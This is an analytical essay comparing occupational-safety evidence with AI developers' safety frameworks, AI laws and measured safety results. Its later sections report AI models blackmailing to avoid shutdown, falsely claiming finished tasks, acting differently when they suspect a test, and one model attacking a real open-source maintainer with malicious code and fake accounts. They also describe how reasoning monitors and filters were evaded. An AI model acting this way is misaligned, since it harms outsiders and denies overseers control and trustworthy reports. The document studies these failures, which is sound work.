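Like many of the most successful programmes, the slips programme combined several types of measure. Gershon and colleagues found an odds ratio of 0.29 at a hospital that introduced safer needles, new disposal containers and new rules together, and the improvement lasted six years. Programmes that combined only ways of persuading or training individuals had little or no effect.

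Most of the successful combinations included engineering. Among nine programmes that combined measures at the level of the group or organisation, the West Virginia training scheme for loggers was the only one without engineering, and it produced no improvement. This pattern could be because training and rules make the equipment work better, which would be an interaction, or because the equipment alone produces nearly all of the benefit.

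A trial could distinguish between these explanations by randomly assigning workplaces to four groups, given the device alone, the training alone, both or neither. Its results would fill in all four rows of the table in the machine example. Most studies of combined programmes compare only the whole package with nothing, which is enough for an employer to decide whether to buy the package but not to work out which parts could be left out.

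Some reported gains are also probably overstated. In the Spanish region of Valencia, officials repeatedly visited firms with many injuries, advised them and threatened sanctions. López-Ruiz and colleagues found an odds ratio of 0.46. Because the officials chose firms with bad records, part of this gain is likely regression to the mean.

### How far to trust the ranking

The review's categories differ from the division between process and engineering. It counts surgeons' double gloves and firefighters' uniforms as engineering, although both are protective gear. After New York's fire department introduced a more protective uniform, leg burns fell by 85%. Head burns also fell, by 40%, even though the uniform did not cover the head, so the fires may have become less dangerous.

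The review puts all laws in a separate category, whatever they require. One American law required hospitals to use safer needles, and needle injuries fell by about a third (a ratio of 0.68). Another required training for surface miners and produced no consistent improvement. By the test used earlier for regulation, the first law counts as engineering and the second as process, so an average across both would be a poor estimate of the effect of either.

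Dyreborg and colleagues rated 38 of the 120 cases as high quality, 32 as moderate and 50 as low. Their best evidence for engineering controls covers the first three years after their introduction. Over longer periods they found only limited evidence, mostly of a small effect. That could mean the gains fade, for example as equipment wears out, or that few researchers follow a device for that long.

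The search for studies ended in July 2015. Bondebjerg, Filges and colleagues (2023), in *Occupational health and safety regulatory interventions to improve the work environment*, searched for studies of safety regulation up to January 2023 and found 28 completed ones, mostly on inspections, with few on training or on how governments write standards. *The Italian National Surveillance System for Occupational Injuries* summarises a review of 17 construction studies up to 2017, in which training again produced no significant fall in non-fatal injuries. The newer work gives no reason to reverse the ranking but adds little support for it.

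A more serious limit for anyone concerned with catastrophes is that only four of the 120 cases covered fatal accidents, and none came from offshore work. The ranking is about cuts, falls, strained backs and needle injuries. It may also hold for explosions, but these studies cannot show that.

### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a distillation tower and overfilled it. A faulty gauge showed the level falling while it was rising, and a separate high-level alarm failed to sound. Flammable liquid overflowed into a disposal drum and shot out of the open stack above it. The vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. All the dead were contractors in or near temporary trailers parked close to the unit.

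The year before, the refinery had recorded the lowest injury rate in its history, well below the average for American refineries, even though three workers died there that year. An independent panel led by former US Secretary of State James Baker concluded in 2007 that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence that its refineries were controlling the risk of fires and explosions.

Suppose a refinery has 50 injuries a year and a 1% annual chance of an explosion that would kill 15 people. A campaign against slips and cuts reduces the injuries to 40. Meanwhile, managers postpone maintenance, and the chance of an explosion doubles to 2%. Expected deaths from explosions rise from 0.15 to 0.30 a year, but in 98 years out of 100 the only visible change will be ten fewer injuries.

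The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the Texas City explosion, found that the refinery's owners had passed up several chances to replace the open stack with a flare, which would have burned the escaping vapour safely. Moving the trailers would have removed people from the danger. Both measures would have made a disaster less likely, and both are high in the hierarchy of controls, but they had little to do with preventing slips and cuts.

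The Board also found serious management failures. Some operators had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days or more without a day off. Managers had cut budgets, tolerated broken instruments and let crews depart from the start-up procedure. Better management might have prevented the overfilling. If the overfilling had happened anyway, a flare and an empty car park would have limited the harm.

A trial that counted injuries at refineries would have missed nearly all of this. The Baker panel recommended that BP track signs of trouble in the plant as well as injuries to workers. Overdue inspections, failed alarms and small leaks are common enough to count, and each can lead to the kind of accident that injury rates do not predict.

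## What AI safety frameworks and laws ask for

AI developers have to decide which signs of trouble to track before any model has caused a catastrophe, so they have no equivalent of a fatal accident rate. The commitments in their safety frameworks are of five kinds:

- Measuring the model, by testing what it can do and how it behaves
- Decision rules, which tie a release or a pause to the results
- Safeguards around the model
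- Changes to the model itself, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests
- Oversight and reporting, inside and outside the company

Safeguards and changes to the model are mostly engineering. The other three kinds are process, although good tests take a lot of technical work.

### Anthropic's framework in full

The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December.

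The policy has four thresholds. Two cover models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, one for known types and the other for new types. The third covers models that companies rely on so heavily that a misaligned one could commit serious sabotage, and the fourth covers models that could automate AI research. For each threshold, Anthropic gives its own plan and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. It says it cannot commit to following the recommendations if its competitors do not.

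| Kind | A clause from the policy |
|---|---|
| Measuring | "Perform systematic alignment assessments to examine Claude's behavioral patterns and propensities" |
| Decision rule | "We will delay AI development and deployment as needed to achieve this" |
| Safeguard | "classifier guards at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers" |
| Change to the model | "AI models have not been deliberately or inadvertently trained with dangerous goals" |
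| Oversight and reporting | "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months" |

Classifier guards are separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous material. The clause on dangerous goals is the closest the policy comes to requiring a change to the model. That clause comes from the industry recommendations, and a developer could also satisfy the recommendation by showing that something else, such as close monitoring, makes its model unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

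Anthropic's promise to delay is narrow. It applies to a "highly capable" model when there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic makes a similar promise when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can show it has contained the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition holds.

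According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original, stricter policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

Anthropic can still pause when neither condition holds. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company stopped the general release of new advanced models in November so that safety and security measures could keep up.

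Even a firm rule needs a measurable threshold. Anthropic counts a model as highly capable if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and use it three times as efficiently. Effective computing power then grows 9-fold (3 × 3) in one year and 81-fold (9 × 9) in two, so doubling the pace means 81-fold growth in one year.

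Anthropic must also find it plausible that automated research caused much of the doubling. Hiring more staff or buying more chips could have caused it instead, so this is another attribution problem. Anthropic revised the threshold in April and July 2026, and concedes that it has been hard to turn into a workable test.

### How the count depends on the coding

We can divide Anthropic's own plan for the four thresholds into 12 measures. The policy also lists five steps for approving a Risk Report, eight governance measures and three commitments that depend on competitors. That makes 28 commitments, some of which overlap.

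| Kind | All 28 commitments | Governance measures counted as one |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring | 4 | 4 |
| Decision rules | 5 | 5 |
| Safeguards | 6 | 6 |
| Changes to the model | 0 | 0 |
| Oversight and reporting | 13 | 6 |

By the first count, 22 of the 28 commitments, or 79%, are process. The eight governance measures include a channel for staff to report violations, an annual outside review and a ban on contracts that would stop employees from raising safety concerns. If we count these eight as one commitment, the process share falls to 71%. The policy also refers to "a number of noteworthy security controls", which we count as one safeguard. Counting each control separately would reduce the process share further.

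Some items could be classified differently. For example, Anthropic plans to keep logs of all its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour. The table lists this as a safeguard but, like an alarm, it is closer to process.

The zero for changes to the model also depends on a strict definition of commitment. Anthropic has to describe its alignment measures in each Risk Report, and it keeps a public Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals for alignment, security, safeguards and policy. A more generous coder could count either as a commitment to change the model. But neither requires Anthropic to make any particular change, and the company describes the roadmap's goals as public targets, not hard commitments.

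The roadmap does show that a developer can promise a technical result. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company built an automated system, compared it with bounties run between April and September, and met the goal in October, almost three months early. An outsider could in principle repeat the comparison. But the goal concerned the strength of a safeguard, not whether the model itself had safe aims.

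### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three types of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It addresses only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release. If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI promises to halt development until it specifies adequate safeguards.

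An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone they choose, decides and can do so without the group. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the full board can reverse them.

OpenAI measures a model's dangerous abilities by testing a version that almost never refuses requests, because an attacker might find a way past the refusals. It treats the result as a minimum, since people may later find ways to make the same model do more.

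OpenAI lists eight claims it could use to argue that a model is safe enough. Three are that the model refuses harmful requests, that it has good values, and that it reliably follows instructions. Four concern safeguards, such as monitoring and limits on what the model can access. The last is that the model cannot act alone, which OpenAI would establish by testing.

Three of the eight claims on this list involve changing the model. OpenAI doesn't have to make any of those three, because one or more claims are enough if they cover every plausible route to severe harm. It could rely entirely on monitoring and restricted access to guard against a misaligned model.

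OpenAI first had to apply the Critical threshold in August 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cybersecurity abilities in Astra, an unreleased model. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI paused work on Astra and began to rewrite the framework after another unreleased model, during a test, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

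OpenAI then required a new monitoring system during reinforcement learning, a stage of training, for its most capable models. The system checks every token, or fragment of text, and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. According to Constantin, it uses about 20% extra computing power. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as the first model to meet the Critical threshold and required stronger safeguards.

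As with the reporting programme in the machine example, a process measure led to an engineering one. The case also shows how the two can fail together. OpenAI had monitoring available but did not switch it on because of a wrong estimate of the model's abilities.

A company can do more than its framework requires. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, lists model alignment alongside sandboxes (closed environments for testing), filters and monitoring. A count of commitments would leave out any alignment work the company does but hasn't promised.

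The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in September 2025, has a similar structure. The company tests its models against "critical capability levels" in areas such as cyberattacks and weapons. Before releasing a model that reaches one of these levels, the company reviews a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe. It extends these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. The framework also covers misaligned models that might resist human control, and suggests automated monitoring of a model's reasoning as one early safeguard.

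Other developers' policies are similar. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation non-profit METR, finds that company policies share conditions for halting development, plans for when and how thoroughly to test models, arrangements for accountability and a process for updating the policy.

### California, the EU and Washington

Governments have turned some of these promises into law. GovAI describes company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act.

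SB 53, which California's governor signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how they test for catastrophic risks, reduce those risks, protect unreleased models from theft and decide whether to release a model. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and must alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers.

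Of the five kinds, SB 53 requires developers to explain their measuring, decision rules and safeguards, and it imposes its own duties mainly in the other two, oversight and reporting. It does not set a maximum level of risk or require a particular safeguard. A developer with a weak framework can therefore comply if it publishes the framework, covers the required topics and does what it promised.

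The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security has ten commitments. Two deal mainly with measuring, one with decision rules and two with safeguards. The other five concern frameworks, reports, responsibilities, incidents and records, so they count as oversight and reporting.

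The code has a stronger decision rule than SB 53. A company that signs it may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable under criteria it has written itself and set in advance. One of the two safeguard commitments includes changes to the model among its examples, such as filtering its training data or teaching it to refuse certain requests. These changes get no share of the total when the commitment is coded by its heading, but they would get one if it were coded by its examples.

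The laws have also added paperwork. In May, OpenAI (2026) introduced a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU code. It uses legal thresholds based on computing power, while OpenAI's own definitions of risk remain in its older framework. Anthropic also addresses extra legal requirements in separate documents.

The US accord of September 2026 relies even more on oversight. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Neither commitment specifies a safeguard or a change to a model. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after that deadline, so some companies may hire their auditors before the standards exist.

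A draft bill in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, comes closer to requiring a technical result. It would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Such limits rank near the top of the hierarchy of controls because they act on the source of the danger. To enforce them, officials would need an agreed way to measure capability growth, and Anthropic's difficulties with its own threshold suggest this would be hard. A model developed under these limits could still be misaligned, so they would not be a standard for alignment either.

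### Why the rules specify procedures

Regulators have often required engineering measures when they had a way to test them, such as the pressure test for steamboat boilers, where an inspector's presence could not change how the boiler behaved.

Legislators have no accepted measure of alignment to write into a similar standard. OpenAI suggests trying to provoke a model into deception or other harmful behaviour, and checking past use for failures. These tests can show that a model is misaligned, but passing them is weaker evidence that it is safe. Anthropic warns that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. If so, a law that required a certain score could reward developers whose models had learned to recognise the tests.

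Testing methods also change faster than laws. In 2024 Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance because the most accurate ones kept changing, and fixed tests could miss new dangers or exaggerate old ones. It also dropped a rule requiring a sixfold safety margin between its current models and a danger threshold, because the science could not support such a precise number. It lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six because frequent testing had taken staff time away from developing better evaluations.

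Anthropic has since also given up detailed lists of controls for future models, calling them too rigid. It now prefers to specify what a developer must be able to argue. This avoids requiring a filter that has become outdated, but it leaves more to the judgement of whoever assesses the argument. Anthropic acknowledges that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's.

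Outsiders can check whether a company followed a procedure more easily than they can evaluate its model. An auditor can see whether a company published a report on time by checking the date. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it kept its main procedural commitments. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a company could pass it even if its risk assessment were wrong, just as a hospital can report full use of a surgical checklist without treating patients any differently.

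These reasons apply less to safeguards than to alignment. A regulator could require monitoring that detects a stated share of simulated attacks, or filters that withstand a stated amount of expert effort. Anthropic uses a standard of this sort for security. It comes from the research organisation RAND, and its levels depend on how capable an attacker the defences can stop. Regulators would need to revise the numbers regularly, but a rule about results would let developers change their methods.

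### Audits

The AI governance literature borrows many of its procedures from older industries, and outside audits are among the most prominent. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want independent experts to examine the most advanced developers using confidential information about their models, computing hardware and decisions. They propose four levels of assurance:

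- Level 1 is the best of current practice. Auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess particular systems.
- Level 2 gives auditors more confidential information and a view of the whole company. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

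Brundage and colleagues want an audit's conclusions to expire when its assumptions no longer hold, because a model or the software around it can change within days. They also want a body to supervise the auditors, like the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States. They warn that audits could become a box-ticking exercise.

Their executive summary argues that financial auditors and product-testing laboratories already handle sensitive information, and that letting companies check their own work has a poor record in other industries. It relies mainly on the fact that established industries use audits, and does not compare accident rates with and without them.

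The fall in injuries after California's random workplace inspections is better evidence. The comparison with AI is loose, since those inspectors worked for a regulator and the study counted injuries rather than catastrophes. Financial audits are a weaker precedent because an accountant can check a company's accounts against its bank records, but no such record exists of what a model would do in a new situation.

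Companies also keep a lot of control over who examines them. OpenAI offers outside testing when it thinks a model warrants it and a suitable tester is available. Anthropic requires a full external review only if a report covers a highly capable model and the report's public version leaves out important information. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can ask for a review at other times. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They see nearly everything and may publish their disagreements, so a review would be more demanding than a check of procedures.

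### Safety cases

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this model will not help anyone build a biological weapon". The developer breaks the claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence. Google DeepMind uses the term, and Anthropic's policy calls for a "strong argument", which is much the same thing. OpenAI writes a Safeguards Report that lists the ways a model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, and the estimated remaining risk.

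This makes it easier to see where an argument is weak. Suppose a developer claims that a model could not copy itself to an outside server, because access limits would stop 95% of attempts and monitoring would stop 90%. If the two fail independently, 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% of attempts would succeed. But if every attempt that gets past the access limits also escapes the monitoring, 5% would succeed, ten times as many. Testing each safeguard separately would not show which case holds. Leveson makes a similar point, that accidents can happen even when every component works as specified.

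Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore platforms after the Piper Alpha fire. It also required emergency shut-off valves on pipelines in the same period, so even a clear fall in accidents would not show how much the safety cases contributed. People who cite safety cases to support AI rules therefore rely more on the reputation of the industries that adopted them than on a measured effect.

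Safety cases can also fail. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. The people who prepared it assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and treated the work as a paperwork exercise. An AI developer that wants to release a model has a similar incentive to look for evidence that the model is safe.

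### Hazard analysis and incident reports

Engineers decide what to guard against using hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm. AI developers call their version threat modelling. OpenAI gives a danger its closest attention only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to undo.

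Requiring that a danger be measurable makes sense for a framework built on thresholds, but it can exclude a serious hazard that nobody has a good test for. OpenAI has a separate research category for models that deliberately underperform on safety tests or try to undermine safeguards. It still plans responses to both, such as assuming that a model is more capable than its test results suggest. The risk analysis for the Titan rocket had a similar gap.

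Incident reporting is somewhat better supported by evidence than the other borrowed practices, at least in individual cases. Pilots' reports of unnecessary terrain alarms led CAST to reduce those alarms. This links the reports to a specific improvement but doesn't show how many crashes they prevented. SB 53 and the EU code require companies to report serious incidents, but a report made after harm has occurred comes later than most of the pilots' warnings. Anthropic's internal reporting channel could catch problems earlier, although it covers violations of the company's policy and not every near miss.

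### Lessons from nuclear history

People working on AI governance often compare AI to nuclear technology, but much of that comparison has little to do with running reactors safely. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works and sorts them into four groups. Three of the groups cover the early development of powerful technologies, rivalry between countries, and international agreements, and the fourth covers domestic safety regulation.

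Hatz defends these comparisons with nuclear technology even though AI has many more uses, is harder to detect and is developed more by private companies. Hatz argues that nuclear history can still supply useful concepts, help people avoid policies that failed and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. These benefits help people think of policies, but they don't depend on evidence that a nuclear practice reduced accidents. A government would need other evidence to predict whether a policy would work.

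In one of the works in the review, Stafford and colleagues modelled a technology race and found that investing in safety can increase the overall risk by encouraging competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. The result is theoretical, but it resembles Mark's account of how American coal companies used roof bolts.

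## What has made AI models measurably safer

AI developers repeat some safety tests from one model to the next and publish many of the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, also tests models from several companies. Some of these results show large gains. But as with new aircraft, it is hard to tell how much each change contributed, because a new model often comes with new training, safeguards and procedures at the same time.

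### Resistance to misuse

Getting dangerous help from some models has become harder. UK AISI's review of models released between 2022 and October 2025 compares two that came out six months apart. Its experts took about ten minutes to find a general way around the first model's protections and more than seven hours for the second. They eventually found a general way around the protections of every system they tested. The comparison may understate the improvement, since the testers presumably became more skilled between the two attempts. But it covers only two models and can't show whether training or filters made the difference.

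In early 2025, Anthropic tested a single model with and without its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters its policy now uses as a benchmark. Of 10,000 computer-generated attacks on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 86% succeeded when the model's own training was its only protection, and 4.4% succeeded with the filters on. The model and the attacks were the same in both tests, so the filters account for the whole difference. Like Kahane's studies of cars, the comparison measures how much a device added to the existing protection. The filters would have made less difference on a model that refused more attacks by itself.

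These filters needed about 24% more computing power. A version from early 2026 provides the same kind of protection with only around 1% more.

### The protections of May 2025

Anthropic first required filters of this kind when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. Its policy at the time required stricter protections for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it could no longer rule this out through testing, so it applied the protections as a precaution.

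Besides the filters, the protections consisted of more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model, including limits on how fast data could leave the systems that stored it. Nobody has published a measure of how much these controls reduced the risk of theft.

The threshold therefore came before the filters, as the reporting programme came before the device in the machine example. By the same reasoning, 100% of the protection the filters gave can be credited to them, and also to the threshold, but to the threshold only if Anthropic would otherwise have released the model without filters.

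Anthropic had published its research on the filters more than three months before the release, so the technical work began before a model reached the threshold. But the policy dated from 2023, and Anthropic's researchers knew they would eventually need such protections, so the threshold could have helped to produce the filters years before any model reached it.

OpenAI put comparable safeguards against biological misuse on its ChatGPT agent in July 2025, about two months after Anthropic. If Anthropic would have added its safeguards when OpenAI did anyway, its own threshold provided about two months of extra protection. We can't infer much about thresholds in general from this comparison, because OpenAI was also acting under a safety framework. A developer with equally capable models and no framework would be a better comparison.

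The threshold probably mainly affected when Anthropic switched the filters on. They were expensive to run and blocked some harmless requests, so a company in a hurry had reasons to wait. The drop from 86% to 4.4% came from how well the filters worked, and a threshold that required weaker filters would have achieved much less.

### False reports of success

Models sometimes claim to have finished a task when they have not. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5 gave deceptive answers such as this in 2.1% of responses, compared with 4.8% for its earlier model o3. Both figures come from conversations chosen to represent ordinary ChatGPT use, which makes them more useful than most test results. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to say when it could not do something. But GPT-5 was also more capable, and a model that fails less often has fewer failures to misreport, so this training may not explain the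 whole 56% fall.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, ran a cleaner experiment the following month, in which the only change was additional training. They trained o3 to follow explicit rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking an instruction, and the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the trained model also mentioned more often in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert actions rarer.

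The tests sometimes change before they can show a trend. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere reported that models from several companies would blackmail a fictional executive to avoid being shut down. The follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), describes four other failures, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. New scenarios are useful because developers can train their models on the old ones, deliberately or by accident. But a failure in a new scenario doesn't show whether models have become better or worse overall.

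Procedures have a more mixed record. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview's alignment before letting its staff use the model widely as an agent, carrying out long tasks by itself. According to *Section 4a*, a set of notes on the system card, the review missed the most worrying behaviour, which Anthropic found later by monitoring internal use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* adds that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier versions of the model. Monitoring may have helped Anthropic correct those versions, but in that case it was one of several steps that led to a change in the model itself.

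### The UK test of July 2026

In July 2026 UK AISI was measuring how well seven models could break into simulated computer networks. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of the test. In ten of them, a model acted against real people or organisations outside the test, and the institute counted 19 such actions. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

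In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the change, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI found no resulting harm, though it says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm.

Several features of the test made this possible:

- UK AISI had deliberately given the models internet access so that they could download tools.
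- It had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, to measure the models' full abilities.
- In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible to solve within the rules.
- Nobody had told the models to leave outsiders alone.
- No monitoring system was watching the runs live. A general security alert exposed the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began.

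These conditions do not explain everything. Mythos 5 also went beyond the task in some runs where it had the information to solve it properly. It did so in 21% of its runs, compared with 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That comparison is rough because the runs were not independent, as one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

None of the 19 actions could have reached anyone without internet access, and 17 of them (89%) would not have happened without Mythos 5. These shares overlap, as in the machine example, so neither the open internet connection nor the model's conduct excuses the other.

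### Replaying the attack

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether Mythos 5 had simply misunderstood who its target was. The model had often stated in its reasoning that the maintainer was part of the simulation. The researchers went back to the point just before it submitted the malicious code and edited the summary of earlier work it was using to continue, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model carry on in a simulated environment.

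Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs, even with 16 such edits. When the researchers asked it directly, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task, so missing information about the target was not the main reason it continued.

An explicit prohibition made much more difference. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 attacked in only three of 25 runs (12%). The original test gave no such instruction, so part of the failure lay in the test's design. Still, such an instruction resembles a process measure, because it works only if the model obeys it.

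### Why newer models attacked less

Järviniemi and colleagues then gave eight models 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason given for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
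| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 0%, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to fail. That is a poor reason to trust a more capable successor, and the rate did rise over the next two OpenAI models in the table. Astra's 32% is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs it said the computer's responses were fabricated.

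Anthropic's models improved sharply after Mythos 5, but the size of the gain depends on the starting point, as it did with American road deaths. The rate fell to 1% or less, from 60% for Mythos 5 or 8% for Opus 4.8. The 8% is probably too low, since most of Opus 4.8's runs reached a length limit before they finished, but Mythos 5 still looks like an unusually bad starting point.

The newer Claude models also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they cannot confidently credit the improvement to better alignment, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only because it is being tested.

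Suppose Opus 5 never attacked when it suspected a test, and otherwise attacked as often as Mythos 5. For these suspicions alone to explain the drop in the overall rate from 60% to 1%, it would have to suspect a test in about 98% of runs. If it suspected one in only half of runs, the rate would be 30%, and something else would have to explain the rest of the drop. Counting written suspicions cannot establish how often it suspected a test, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

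Anthropic has some evidence that training helped. In September 2026, it assessed four other incidents, in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests, and identified a problem it calls biased reasoning. Mythos 5, for example, had interpreted strong evidence that it was on the real internet as evidence of a simulation, which allowed it to continue. Biased reasoning has generally become less common in newer models. When Anthropic added more alignment exercises to the reinforcement learning stage of training, the problem decreased further on a test the exercises did not cover.

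That experiment supports a role for training, but it measured only the reasoning, not the attacks. The cause of the problem is also uncertain. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish a task. Anthropic looked for signs of this and found some biased reasoning during training, but the bias did not increase as training went on.

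XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) presents the two organisations as disagreeing about whether training or test awareness made the newer models behave better. Both explanations could be partly right. To separate them, researchers would need to change a model's awareness of the test without changing its training.

In 2025, Anthropic suppressed internal activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with recognising a test. Harmful behaviour became more common in some scenarios, which suggests that the model had been behaving better because it recognised the tests. The same method could show how much of the drop in harmful behaviour after Mythos 5 would remain if models didn't recognise they were being tested.

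### Tests that disagree

In Anthropic's own simulation of its incident with Mythos 5, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In UK AISI's scenarios, the two newer models took a harmful action 1% of the time or less. Anthropic found a fall of about 60%, and UK AISI found a fall of more than 98%. The scenarios and the definitions of a harmful action differed, so neither figure measures how much safer the newer models are in general.

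In Anthropic's version, the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. They may therefore have behaved worse than they would in real use, whereas a model that identifies its situation as an alignment test may behave better. Models also sometimes treat real situations as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that one did so in 0.76% of the company's real internal traffic.

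The tests before release had given little warning. In its system card, Anthropic rated Mythos 5's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8, but it had never tested the model on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the rules. Earlier work by UK AISI had not found this kind of problem either. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed sabotage of safety research in four models. A good score showed only that a model had avoided the failures somebody had thought to test for, and UK AISI calls alignment tests "nascent".

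Anthropic has since added such an exercise to its tests. This should catch more problems, but as a result the next system card will measure something slightly different from the last one.

### Safeguards that depend on the model

Anthropic replayed its three main incidents to check which safeguards would have stopped them. The cyber filters on Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, would have blocked all three, and the system that blocks dangerous actions in Anthropic's coding product would have blocked two. The incidents happened during tests meant to measure the models' full abilities, so these safeguards were off or absent. The replay is good evidence that ordinary users face less danger than the raw test results suggest.

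Anthropic also tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run and flag sabotage or recklessness, but these did worse. They caught the other incidents but missed the one with Mythos 5, because the monitor concluded from the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

The monitor's effect therefore depended on the model's alignment. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of harmful actions when the model's reasoning describes them accurately, but only 10% when the reasoning explains them away. If half of the harmful actions come with misleading reasoning, the monitor catches 50% overall. Better training that cut this share from half to 10% would raise the figure to 82% with the same monitor. Dividing the credit for that gain between alignment and safeguards would be as arbitrary as dividing the credit for the lives that the device and the law saved together.

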